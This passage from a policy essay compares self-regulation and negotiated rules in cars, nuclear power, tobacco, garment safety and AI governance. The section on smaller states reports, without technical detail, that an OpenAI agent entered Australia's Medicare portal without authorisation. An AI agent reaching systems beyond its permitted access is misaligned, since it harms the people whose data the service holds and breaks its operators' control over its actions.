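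Reaching 140 g/km by 2008 required an average cut of about 2.2% a year from 1995. The ICCT reported annual cuts of between 0.6% and 2.2% from 1998 to 2006, so the industry's best year only matched the average it needed. The campaign group Transport & Environment wrote in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that by 2006 it was already clear the industry would miss the target. New cars sold in 2008 averaged about 154 g/km, 17% below the 1995 level instead of the 25% the target required.

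The European Union then made the limits compulsory. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), a 2007 review had found progress toward 140 g/km but concluded that the Union would not reach 120 g/km by 2012 without further measures. The regulation set an average of 130 g/km, gave each manufacturer its own target and charged those that exceeded it. According to the International Energy Agency's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, the requirement covered 65% of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015.

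The law required average emissions to fall from 154 g/km in 2008 to 130 in 2015, or by about 2.4% a year, which was hardly faster than the agreement had required. Its main advantage was therefore that it made each company responsible for its own cars, so a manufacturer could no longer rely on its competitors to make the cuts.

ICCT credits compulsory standards with a marked improvement in emissions, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement they caused. Transport & Environment listed several reasons for manufacturers to introduce fuel-saving technology in 2008, including record oil prices, new taxes based on carbon dioxide and the coming regulation. All these averages come from laboratory tests. The gap between test results and emissions on the road later grew, so official figures overstate what the law achieved.

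### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The strongest case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Reactor operators feared that another accident anywhere in the country could turn the public and the government against all of them. Within the year they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants.

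INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other operators, and INPO reports its findings privately to the company inspected. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described how this created peer pressure among executives. A chief executive whose plant did badly had to face others whose businesses depended on his improving it. According to King and Lenox, Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

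The industry relied on the threat of federal action as well as embarrassment. An operator that ignored its peers could expect to face the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could inspect any plant and order it to close. Rees called the NRC a "gorilla in the closet." King and Lenox reported that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

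INPO had other advantages over Responsible Care. It dealt with far fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival. These differences make it hard to tell how much of INPO's success came from the regulator.

Critics have questioned whether the regulator was as forceful as this account requires. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, quoted an NRC official complaining in 1987 that the commission had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself." If he was right, either peer pressure achieved more on its own than King and Lenox thought, or the plants were less safe than Rees believed. POGO was campaigning for stricter regulation and chose quotations that supported its case, but this complaint came from inside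 the agency.

A regulator may have reason to rely on operators to inspect one another. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) argues that poor management plays an important part in nuclear accidents and that the NRC is badly prepared to assess it. An engineer who runs a similar plant may notice a careless control room sooner than an official who mainly checks equipment. Peer inspection could therefore benefit the public in a way that ordinary regulation does not, as long as the regulator learns of serious problems.

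The evidence that INPO made plants safer is weaker than the evidence about the chemical industry. Rees based his conclusion on a detailed study of the institutions and had no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out that in concentrated industries nearly every company joins such a program at the same time, so there are no non-members to compare. The NRC also changed its own rules after the accident, and operators gained experience, both of which could also have made plants safer.

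Serious accidents are also too rare to settle the question. In 1985 a dissenting NRC commissioner said the commission put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%. The United States had none in that time. This is consistent with Rees's account, but by the commission's estimate there was about an even chance of avoiding an accident without any improvement.

### What would have happened otherwise?

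A pledge by American food companies shows that judging whether a promise was kept depends heavily on the comparison used. In 2010, 16 large manufacturers formally promised to sell 1 trillion fewer calories by 2012 than they had sold in 2007. They sold 6.4 trillion fewer, more than six times the promised cut, so they appeared to have kept their promise. Daily calories sold per person fell by 78 for these companies and by 11 for the others.

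A second evaluation, also reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, used purchases from 2000 to 2008 to project what households would have bought without the pledge. Households bought more calories than projected from the participating companies and fewer from other brands. The companies may have promised something that was already happening. However, the projection treated 2008 as the last year before the pledge, although the companies began the initiative in 2009 and made the formal promise in 2010. A different starting point might have changed the result.

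Blanchard and colleagues found 17 studies of seven food partnerships in four countries. The studies found mixed effects on purchases and on the salt content of food. Of the 12 studies that measured outcomes, eight were of low quality, and half did not adequately separate the effect of taking part from other changes. Three of the five studies with positive results had possible conflicts of interest, such as funding from the food industry. Better studies might find larger benefits or none.

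Environmental programs have a similar record. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's 2003 review, *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, concluded that most programs seemed to meet their targets, but that few had clearly improved on what would have happened anyway. Later studies disagree. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported that some researchers find that voluntary programs reduce pollution effectively, while others find, "with equal conviction," that they do nothing or make it worse.

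None of these comparisons includes the law that might have been passed instead of the pledge, and the car agreement shows why that matters. If the European Union could have passed a binding limit of 140 g/km in 1998, and manufacturers would have met it by 2008, then the average new car sold in 2008 emitted 14 g/km more carbon dioxide than it would have under the law, or about 2.8 tonnes more over 200,000 km. But if no law could have passed before 2009, the agreement didn't delay one, and any part it played in the fall from 186 to 154 g/km was a gain.

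Knai and colleagues suspected that the Responsibility Deal made improvements in public health harder, at least for a few years, because companies persuaded the government that they were part of the solution. England eventually made calorie labels compulsory for large restaurant businesses in 2022. Nobody can show that it would have done so earlier without the Deal, particularly since the ministers who created it did not want to legislate.

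Responsible Care did not prevent regulation. Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the rules that followed required chemical plants to install better pollution controls. The program may still have weakened later laws, but comparing pollution at different plants can't detect that. INPO supplemented federal regulation rather than replacing it, so its effect should be judged against the same federal regulator working without the industry's inspectors. Those inspectors probably added something, even if Rees overstated how much.

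### Is there a pattern?

| Promise | Threat | Outside checking | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Loss of public trust; stricter laws | None required before 2002 | Expulsion, but unused when King and Lenox wrote | No average gain on pollution, perhaps a loss; fewer accidents |
| INPO | Public and political reaction to another accident | Staff of other operators; federal regulator | Regulator could close a plant | Probably safer plants, but no comparison group |
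| European car agreement | European law | Official data on new cars | None for individual companies | Missed target; binding limits in 2009 |
| Responsibility Deal | Weak | None; companies reported on themselves | None | Few actions that were clearly new |

King and Lenox suggested, based on the chemical and nuclear cases, that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders," people who know enough to judge a company but do not belong to its industry. Andrew King later wrote similarly in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs combine impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The four cases in the table fit this view but are too few to establish it. INPO is the only clear success, and it differed from the others in the number of companies and the amount of competition as well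 as in the strength of its regulator.

The choice of cases makes it even harder to draw a general conclusion. Nash observed in a chapter for the US National Academies that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe. These industries may have been unusually difficult to reform. All four programs were also large enough to attract researchers, who may have overlooked smaller agreements that worked. The promises in the table came mainly from industry, whereas unions helped to negotiate the Bangladesh factory accord.

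The carmakers missed their target even though it was precise, officials monitored their progress and the legislature was able to act, so those conditions do not guarantee success. The fall in accidents at chemical plants is evidence against the claim that companies never improve without outside penalties. It suggests that a promise is more likely to work when breaking it would hurt the company. A government has more reason to insist on checks and penalties when most of the harm would fall on other people.

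## When have weaker parties gained from negotiated rules?

Weaker parties have sometimes gained a great deal from negotiated rules, usually because someone else could act if the firm broke its promise. After a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, unions obtained the right to take clothing brands to arbitration over safety. Lawsuits by US state governments forced tobacco companies to accept limits on advertising in 1998. Researchers have also proposed that weaker parties could gain influence through sanctions held in reserve, alliances, and rules that a stronger party will accept because they are not binding.

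### Persuasion first, sanctions in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed that regulators should begin with persuasion and use harsher measures only if a firm does not cooperate. They called this an enforcement pyramid. Their example has persuasion at the base, followed by a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and the permanent loss of the firm's license. They expected regulators to use each step less often than the one below it, and to move back down when the firm reforms.

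The middle steps matter because an extreme sanction is often an empty threat. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it for an ordinary offense, since the public would find the punishment excessive. The station knows this and can ignore the agency. The threat of a modest fine is more believable, particularly if worse penalties may follow.

Ayres and Braithwaite used an example from the political scientist John Scholz to explain why firms might respond to persuasion. An agency can enforce pollution rules flexibly or strictly, and a firm can cooperate or evade them. The table gives the pollution removed and the firm's costs:

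| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. So the firm evades and the agency is strict, which removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

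If the agency and the firm meet every year, the agency can be flexible after a year in which the firm cooperated and strict after a year in which it evaded the rules. A firm that starts to evade then saves $1 million in the first year but pays an extra $1 million in every later year. Cooperation is cheaper as long as the firm gives a cost next year more than half the weight of the same cost today.

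This works only if the agency responds to evasion. If it stays flexible because the firm has won over its officials, the firm pays $1 million a year and the public gets half the reduction it could have had. Ayres and Braithwaite saw a dilemma here, because the repeated contact that helps an agency and a firm cooperate also gives them time to become too friendly or arrange bribes. Moving inspectors around makes both corruption and cooperation harder.

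Ayres and Braithwaite's solution was "tripartism," which gives a public-interest group three rights: to see all the information the regulator has, to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and to sue or prosecute the firm just as the regulator can. The group can then punish a firm that the regulator has let off, and put pressure on the regulator too. They counted trade unions as public-interest groups in workplace safety, even though unions also pursue their members' interests. Because a firm might win over the group as well as the regulator, they wanted rival groups to compete for the group's place.

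Tripartism goes further than negotiated rulemaking, in which a group loses its seat once the committee finishes its work. But Ayres and Braithwaite designed it mainly for enforcing existing rules, and thought that writing new ones would require wider participation. They also warned that it would fail if the weaker party had no power base and no source of information, so they wanted governments to help such groups hire technical experts. They described their case for tripartism as purely theoretical, though most Australian states had recently given workers' safety representatives similar rights.

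### Recruiting allies

A poor country may not have enough inspectors or lawyers to use the upper steps of a pyramid. In *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, Braithwaite (2005) suggested that its government could instead recruit more allies at each step. The government would first rely on the firm to regulate itself. If that failed, it could bring in two partners, such as a professional association and a campaign group, and then two more if the firm still did not respond.

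A campaign group can do the same when its own government is indifferent or hostile. In Braithwaite's example, a local human rights group first criticizes an abusive company on its own, then seeks help from Human Rights Watch and a sympathetic foreign embassy, and later from United Nations agencies and investigative journalists. Weaker parties can also set one powerful party against another, for instance by persuading the European Union to object to an American company's conduct.

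The strategy requires some existing power. Braithwaite accepted that regulation still needs a severe sanction at the top of the pyramid, and that only groups with enough connections can keep adding partners. He also acknowledged that networks in many developing countries serve big business and ruling families better than they serve the poor. Companies can recruit allies too, and they usually have more money to spend on them.

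Braithwaite also proposed paying whistleblowers to take legal action. Under the American False Claims Act, a private person can sue someone who has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered. These cases recovered more than $12 billion between 1986, when Congress strengthened the law, and the time he wrote. A senior employee who knows what a company is hiding can provide the expertise that a small agency lacks. But this approach requires a law with substantial penalties, so it cannot enforce a purely voluntary pledge.

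### Can non-binding rules help the weak?

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that soft law can help strong and weak states reach a compromise. A weak state often wants binding law because it limits what stronger states can do. A powerful state needs less protection and may refuse to give an international court authority over its decisions. A softer agreement can give the weak state some predictability without making the powerful one give up as much control.

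The two sides can trade one feature of a law for another. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) explain in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that Abbott and Snidal measured how "hard" a law is by its precision, how strongly it obliges the parties, and whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply it. A weak state might give up its demand for a court in return for a precise promise, because other countries could easily see when the powerful state broke it.

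Abbott and Snidal cite the Soviet Union, which could dominate its Eastern European allies by force but found this inefficient. From the mid-1950s it offered them subsidized fuel and raw materials if they accepted its control, using a trade organization with few firm legal obligations. The allies gained something, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Randall Stone, who studied informal practices in international organizations, was less hopeful. He argued that informal governance exists "primarily to serve the interests of powerful states," while formal rules generally protect the weak (quoted in Koremenos 2014). His view can be consistent with Abbott and Snidal's, since an informal rule can be better for a weak state than no rule but worse than a formal one.

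Shaffer and Pollack found that smaller states also use soft law to resist rules made by powerful ones, for example by promoting rival principles in an organization where they have more support. Powerful states can respond by negotiating with smaller states one at a time and playing them off against each other. But smaller states may regain some influence later, because they control how their own officials apply an agreement.

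### The Bangladesh accord

Under the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, the weaker party was organized and promises could be enforced. The Accord was not strictly negotiated regulation, because the Bangladeshi government did not sign it, but it shows what people outside a company can do when they have rights of their own.

Labor groups had been seeking such an agreement for years. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labor rights groups, the clothing company Gap helped shape an early text in 2011 but announced in October 2012 that it would run its own monitoring program instead. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, and the German retailer Tchibo signed, but the agreement needed four companies to take effect. Even after a fire at the Tazreen garment factory killed more than 100 workers that November, too few companies signed.

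In April 2013 the collapse of Rana Plaza, a building that housed several garment factories, killed more than 1,000 workers and critically injured thousands more, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Soon afterward 40 brands and retailers signed a new safety agreement with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions. The agreement had 220 participating brands by July 2015.

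Under the accord, independent engineers inspected factories and published their reports, and each factory received a schedule of repairs. Brands had to require these repairs from their suppliers, stop buying from any that refused, and agree to commercial terms that made the work affordable. Unions and brands were equally represented on the committee that ran the program. The unions had all three rights that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended: information, a place in decisions, and the power to bring a case.

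The unions used that power in 2016 by filing claims against two brands. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* explains that the cases were about whether the brands had made their suppliers meet the repair deadlines and had negotiated terms that allowed suppliers to pay for the work. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that the tribunal agreed in September 2017 to hear the claims, but both brands settled before it decided whether they had broken the agreement. The first case settled about 17 months after the unions filed it, and the second about 15 months after filing.

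In the second settlement, the brand agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund supporting the unions' work on pay and conditions, according to IndustriALL. The repair money averaged about $13,000 or less per factory. The settlement was small for a global company, but the unions called it one of the largest payments a brand had made to fix dangers in its supply chain. The tribunal ordered that the names of the accused brands remain confidential, so the brands escaped much of the embarrassment that might have deterred others.

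The accord's inspectors checked more than 1,600 factories. By the program's own figures, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections when the accord's original term ended in May 2018. But many factories had missed their deadlines, and expensive work such as installing fire alarms and sprinklers was often unfinished.

Gap, Walmart and other mostly North American companies set up a rival program, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in July 2013. Like the accord, it inspected factories and published repair plans, but unions did not sign it and could not take its members to arbitration. The Alliance worked with several hundred factories, far fewer than the accord did. When it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of the required repairs.

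These figures give no sign that arbitration sped up repairs, but they are poor evidence that it didn't, or that a program run by companies works just as well. Each program reported on its own factories, the Alliance had several more months, and it dropped factories that fell too far behind. The programs also used similar standards and shared many factories, so repairs required by one could improve the other's results. And companies that had refused to sign the accord had a strong reason to show that their alternative worked, so the figures don't show how the Alliance would have performed without a stricter program beside it.

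The accord took power from companies and gave some of it to workers, but Bangladeshi factory owners had no seat on the committee that ran the program, even though they had to carry out the repairs and often pay for them. The owners and the government came to resent foreign control, and in 2020 a new national body took over the accord's work in Bangladesh, with factory owners on its board alongside brands and unions.

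### The American tobacco settlement

For decades, American smokers who sued cigarette companies nearly always lost. The companies could outspend them and argued that smokers had chosen to take the risk. The plaintiffs were typical one-shotters, people who rarely go to court, while the companies were experienced repeat players.

In 1994 Mississippi took a different approach and sued the tobacco companies for what it had spent treating poor people with smoking-related diseases. The companies' usual defense, that smokers had chosen to take the risk, was much weaker against a state. Other states filed similar suits. Many hired private lawyers who paid the costs of the case in return for a share of any winnings, so even poor states could continue. Internal documents showed that the companies had known far more about the dangers of smoking than they had admitted. In 1996 Liggett, a small manufacturer,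 broke with the others and settled.

The states and the companies reached a broad deal in 1997 that would have confirmed federal regulation of tobacco and limited the companies' liability. The deal needed an act of Congress, but Congress never passed one. Four states settled separately, and in November 1998 the other 46 signed a narrower agreement with the four largest companies.

The companies promised about $206 billion over the first 25 years and further payments after that. They agreed not to target young people and to give up billboards, cartoon characters and clothing with cigarette logos. They also closed industry bodies that had spread doubt about the dangers of smoking, published millions of internal documents and paid for a national campaign against youth smoking. Courts could enforce these terms, and individual smokers kept their right to sue.

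Smoking among American teenagers fell sharply over the next few years. The settlement probably contributed, but so did higher cigarette taxes and other campaigns. Part of the settlement's effect came through prices, since the leading manufacturers immediately raised theirs by 45 cents a pack. Smokers therefore paid much of the cost, though many were poor and none had taken part in the talks.

The settlement also gave states an interest in the industry's survival, because the annual payments fall when national cigarette sales fall. This incentive does little to discourage a single state from reducing smoking. If a state accounts for 2% of national sales and halves its smoking, national sales fall by 1%, so the state loses only about 1% of its payment while its own residents get all the health benefits. The incentive is stronger when the companies themselves are threatened. In 2003 an Illinois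 judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict won by smokers, and the company warned that it might miss its next settlement payment. More than 30 states, which had earlier sued the company themselves, asked for a smaller bond.

Other terms protected the established manufacturers. They could reduce their payments if they lost sales to companies outside the agreement, but a state could avoid its share of the reduction by passing and enforcing a law that made those companies deposit money for every cigarette they sold. A state that did not enforce such a law risked losing as much as a whole year's payment. The deposits had a public health argument behind them, since new companies could otherwise have sold cheap cigarettes without setting anything aside for future lawsuits. They also discouraged competition with the four companies whose conduct had led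 to the lawsuits.

An AI agreement funded by a charge on companies' revenue could create the same problem. Governments that came to depend on the money would have a reason to protect the companies that paid it. Charging a fixed fine or sending the money directly to the people harmed would avoid this.

### Smaller states and AI companies

Countries that buy advanced AI from abroad resemble the American states before they sued, because each has problems with a powerful industry but little influence over it on its own. Many have begun with memoranda of understanding, which are statements of how a government and a company intend to work together. The United Kingdom signed legally non-binding memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. They cover investment, the use of AI in public services, and cooperation with the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced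 models.

These memoranda are about as soft as an agreement can be by Abbott and Snidal's three measures, since they contain few precise promises, create no legal obligation and give no outside body the authority to interpret them. They can still help a government that has no legal right to test a model before its release, because voluntary access may be the only kind available. Unlike most countries, the United Kingdom has an institute whose specialists run tests that are useful to developers, so it also has something to offer in return.

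When a memorandum covers both safety and investment, officials who hope the company will build a data center may hesitate to criticize its safeguards. Signing memoranda one country at a time also lets companies make a slightly different offer to each government, much as powerful states do in bilateral talks.

Some politicians want middle powers (countries with some international influence but much less than the United States or China) to bargain together. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called for broader cooperation among such countries. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. Proposals of this kind include buying AI services jointly, setting common conditions for access to their markets and sharing the cost of testing.

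Countries could gain bargaining power by making the same demand together. Suppose an AI company earns $50 million in profit from each of ten countries, and adding a safeguard they all want would cost it $200 million, however many countries it serves. If only one country demands the safeguard, the company would lose less by leaving that country than by complying. If all ten demand it, leaving would cost the company $500 million, so it is better off adding the safeguard.

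The coalition can lose a few members and still succeed. If six countries drop out, the company does equally well by staying in the other four or leaving, so it has to win over seven before leaving costs less. But countries, like firms, may free-ride. Once the company has built the safeguard, it may offer it everywhere, and a country that stayed out might get a data center as well as the safeguard. Members could discourage this by agreeing in advance not to negotiate separately, or by requiring the company to give all of them any better terms it offers to one.

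The example also assumes that each country can do without the company's product, which is easier if government agencies use several suppliers or can switch to a model they run themselves.

Australia had a more specific grievance. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks on its own, entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Australia already has laws against unauthorized access to computers, so it could begin asking questions without a new AI law. But these offenses usually depend on what a person knew or intended, which is hard to establish when no person specified the steps the software took. Most of the people who developed the agent were also outside Australian jurisdiction, so investigators would need help from the company or from American authorities.

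Australia's bargaining position was also weaker than it might have been because its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and did not go ahead with earlier proposals for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI. OpenAI therefore had less reason to fear a strict Australian law if it refused new commitments. The incident could change that by making such a law more popular, but public attention fades, and a quick agreement with the company might remove the pressure before Parliament acted.

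Under Braithwaite's strategy, Australia would add partners in stages. It could first ask OpenAI for a full account of what happened and a plan to prevent it from happening again, then bring in its own privacy regulator and independent security researchers. If the company still didn't cooperate, Australia could work with other governments that use the same models, including some with legal powers that Australia lacks. This would be more likely to persuade the company if those governments considered themselves at risk, because they would then have their own reasons to keep pressing it after it had satisfied Australia.

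### Who has a lawsuit, a union or a disaster?

The successes in Bangladesh and the United States arguably depended on unusual circumstances. Brands signed a binding agreement only after more than 1,000 people had died, and tobacco companies made concessions only when they faced many lawsuits from governments. In both cases, the weaker side included organizations that could keep up the pressure for years.

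The Tazreen fire did not produce a binding agreement, so a disaster alone was not enough. When Rana Plaza collapsed a few months later, unions and campaigners already had a draft that brands could adapt and sign quickly. Decades of research into the harms of smoking likewise gave the states evidence for their tobacco lawsuits. Preparation mattered in both cases, and groups worried about AI can also draft agreements and collect evidence before they have much bargaining power.

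Some people affected by AI already have the means to bargain. Authors brought a copyright class action against Anthropic for downloading their books from pirate libraries, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book. The authors had a recognized legal right, and the company's records showed which books it had copied. Hollywood writers, who had a strong union, won limits on studios' use of AI by striking in 2023. But the writers were bargaining with their employers, and the authors were compensated for past copying rather than given a say in how companies develop future models.

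People who believe a chatbot has harmed them or a relative can sue, and some families have. They usually have to show that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult when the person was already ill or in distress. They also need the company's records, and a settlement may keep those records private. Workers without a union and small businesses that lose customers to an AI product may have no legal claim, because the law often permits the competition that hurts them. Smaller AI developers are better placed because they have trade associations and know the industry well, but their interests may differ from the public's.

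The people at risk from a future AI catastrophe have the least bargaining power. They cannot sue over an injury that has not happened, and most do not know whether they will be among the victims. Campaign groups can speak for them, but rarely see a company's internal tests and have no general right to enforce its promises. These groups lack the information and power that Ayres and Braithwaite considered essential.

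Without waiting for a disaster, a government could give such groups some of what the Bangladeshi unions had. It could give them access to safety reports under confidentiality rules, pay for independent experts, and let them bring a complaint before a tribunal when a company breaks a commitment. Companies would have reason to resist, since these rights would make their promises harder to break. The government would therefore need bargaining power of its own to secure these rights.

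## What if the government is the stronger party?

A government strong enough to win such rights for the public can also use its strength to get things that no law entitles it to. Most large firms depend on official decisions about licenses, permits, contracts or inspections. An official who controls one of these decisions can threaten to rule against a firm unless it does something unrelated to the decision.

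Suppose an agency wants a manufacturer to add a safety switch to a product but has no legal power to require one. The switch would cost the firm $2 million. The agency must also approve the firm's next product, and each month of delay costs the firm $5 million. If an official hints that approval will be slow without the switch, the firm will probably add it. Even if the firm were certain to win a lawsuit, a six-month case would cost it $30 million in delay. And because the firm adds the switch "voluntarily," a court has no order to review and outsiders have little evidence of the pressure.

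### Arm-twisting and its defense

In a 1997 article, the law professor Lars Noah used the term "administrative arm-twisting" for an agency's threat to impose a sanction or withhold a benefit unless a firm meets a demand the agency could not impose directly. Noah worried that agencies could use such threats to escape the limits Congress had placed on their powers. Firms seldom sue over them, since they will need the same agency's goodwill again. Being a repeat player can therefore weaken a firm against its own regulator, even though, as Galanter showed, it helps the firm against a one-time opponent.

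A threat may be better than a law when nobody yet knows what the law should require. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, argued this for rapidly changing industries, for example just after the invention of a new technology or business model. An early rule may rest on a mistake and be hard to repeal, while officials can easily drop a threat. Wu thought informal methods were much harder to justify in settled industries. By his reasoning, frontier AI is a better candidate for regulation by threat than car manufacturing.

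Brito (2014) replied that Wu was defending threats an agency could not enforce, and that such threats let officials make policy outside the procedures that hold them to account.

Noah and Wu disagree less than they seem to. Uncertainty is a good reason for an agency to delay a rule it has the power to write, and to tell firms in the meantime what it expects, but it is not a reason to demand something the agency could never require. But nobody may know how far an old statute covers a new technology, so officials can sincerely believe they have a power that a court would deny them. An agency can also keep relying on a threat after the uncertainty that justified it has passed, because it has little reason to write a rule when firms already meet its demands.

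### What the Constitution forbids

The US Supreme Court has limited officials' use of threats to suppress speech. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it reminded distributors in its notices that it recommended prosecutions to the attorney general, and a police officer visited to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued. The Court held that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, with no hearing and no prompt review by a judge.

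In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She allegedly made the offer after a school shooting in 2018. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may criticize a group and enforce valid laws against it, but may not coerce others into punishing it for its views. The Court had to assume that the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Vullo had made the offer. In 2025 an appeals court found her immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

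In both cases the official pressured a business that had no stake in the argument. The distributor had other books to sell and the insurer had other customers, so giving in was cheaper than fighting. Such indirect pressure can therefore work even when the intended target would have resisted direct pressure.

The two decisions protect only speech, so they do not cover most arm-twisting. The manufacturer that added a safety switch to avoid a delay could not rely on them. It would have to argue that the agency had exceeded its statutory powers.

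### Regulation by deal

Sometimes the government strikes a bargain instead of making a rule. On July 23, 2025, Columbia University announced that it would make concessions to the Trump administration to regain its eligibility for federal funding. David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, called this "regulation by deal" in Balkinization's *Regulation by Deal Comes to Higher Ed* (2025). The agreement looked like the enforcement settlements that agencies have long used, but Pozen pointed out that no thorough investigation or finding of misconduct preceded it. Verfassungsblog's *Bullying Universities* (2025) adds that a bargain with a single institution can be much more detailed and intrusive than any general rule.

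The administration argued that Columbia had violated the civil rights of Jewish and Israeli students. According to Harvard Magazine (2025), both sides claimed victory, and Columbia's leaders said they had kept their independence and academic freedom.

Columbia's settlement with the government was cheap compared with losing its federal funding. *How Bad is the Columbia Settlement Agreement?* (Dorf on Law, 2025) calculates that the university gave up a little over $221 million to protect something like $4 billion in research grants, or about 5.5 cents for every dollar at risk. But the government had created that risk by canceling $400 million in grants and threatening the rest. Compared with its position before the threat, Columbia lost the $221 million. Under Wertheimer's account of coercion, the second comparison is the relevant one if Columbia had a right to the grants.

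By November 2025, five universities had signed such agreements. The National Association of Scholars' *Columbia and Beyond* lists payments of $200 million for Columbia, $50 million for Brown and $30 million for Cornell, and nothing for the University of Pennsylvania or the University of Virginia. Without a published scale of penalties, none of the universities could check whether its payment was fair. A memo published by the Knight First Amendment Institute opposed a similar deal for Yale, arguing that some terms were too vague to be predictable and that others punished past conduct that had been lawful. The government froze $175 million of the University of Pennsylvania's funding because a transgender swimmer had competed on the women's team, at a time when the rules at least allowed her to.

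Harvard sued the government instead of settling, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had unlawfully cut off more than $2 billion of the university's research grants. The government appealed. Harvard has the largest endowment of any university, so its victory is weak evidence that a poorer one could have afforded to refuse to settle.

The administration made a different kind of bargain with the chip designers Nvidia and AMD in August 2025. In April it had begun requiring licenses to export two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, to China. The companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales in return for the licenses. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

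Lawyers questioned whether the government could charge for an export license at all, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 statute forbids fees for license applications. But the companies had no reason to sue, because 85% of the revenue was better than none. The people with the strongest grounds for complaint were outside the deal, because if the chips could strengthen China's military, a payment to the US Treasury would not make anyone safer. The administration replied that the H20 was outdated and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is a reason to grant the licenses but not to charge for them.

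In January 2026 the government imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, including some on their way to China. This at least gave the charge a published legal basis.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) has an unusually full public record. Both sides accept most of the facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

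American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without human control. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

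Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It said it had never objected to particular military operations, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not have a veto. It also worried about practical reliability. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he later argued on television that weapons developers are part of the department's supply chain, so a product they are not allowed to use for weapons is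 a risk to it.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk," a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. A day later, Michael emailed the company about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

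Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, one for each statute. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation challenged there. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in military procurement during an active conflict.

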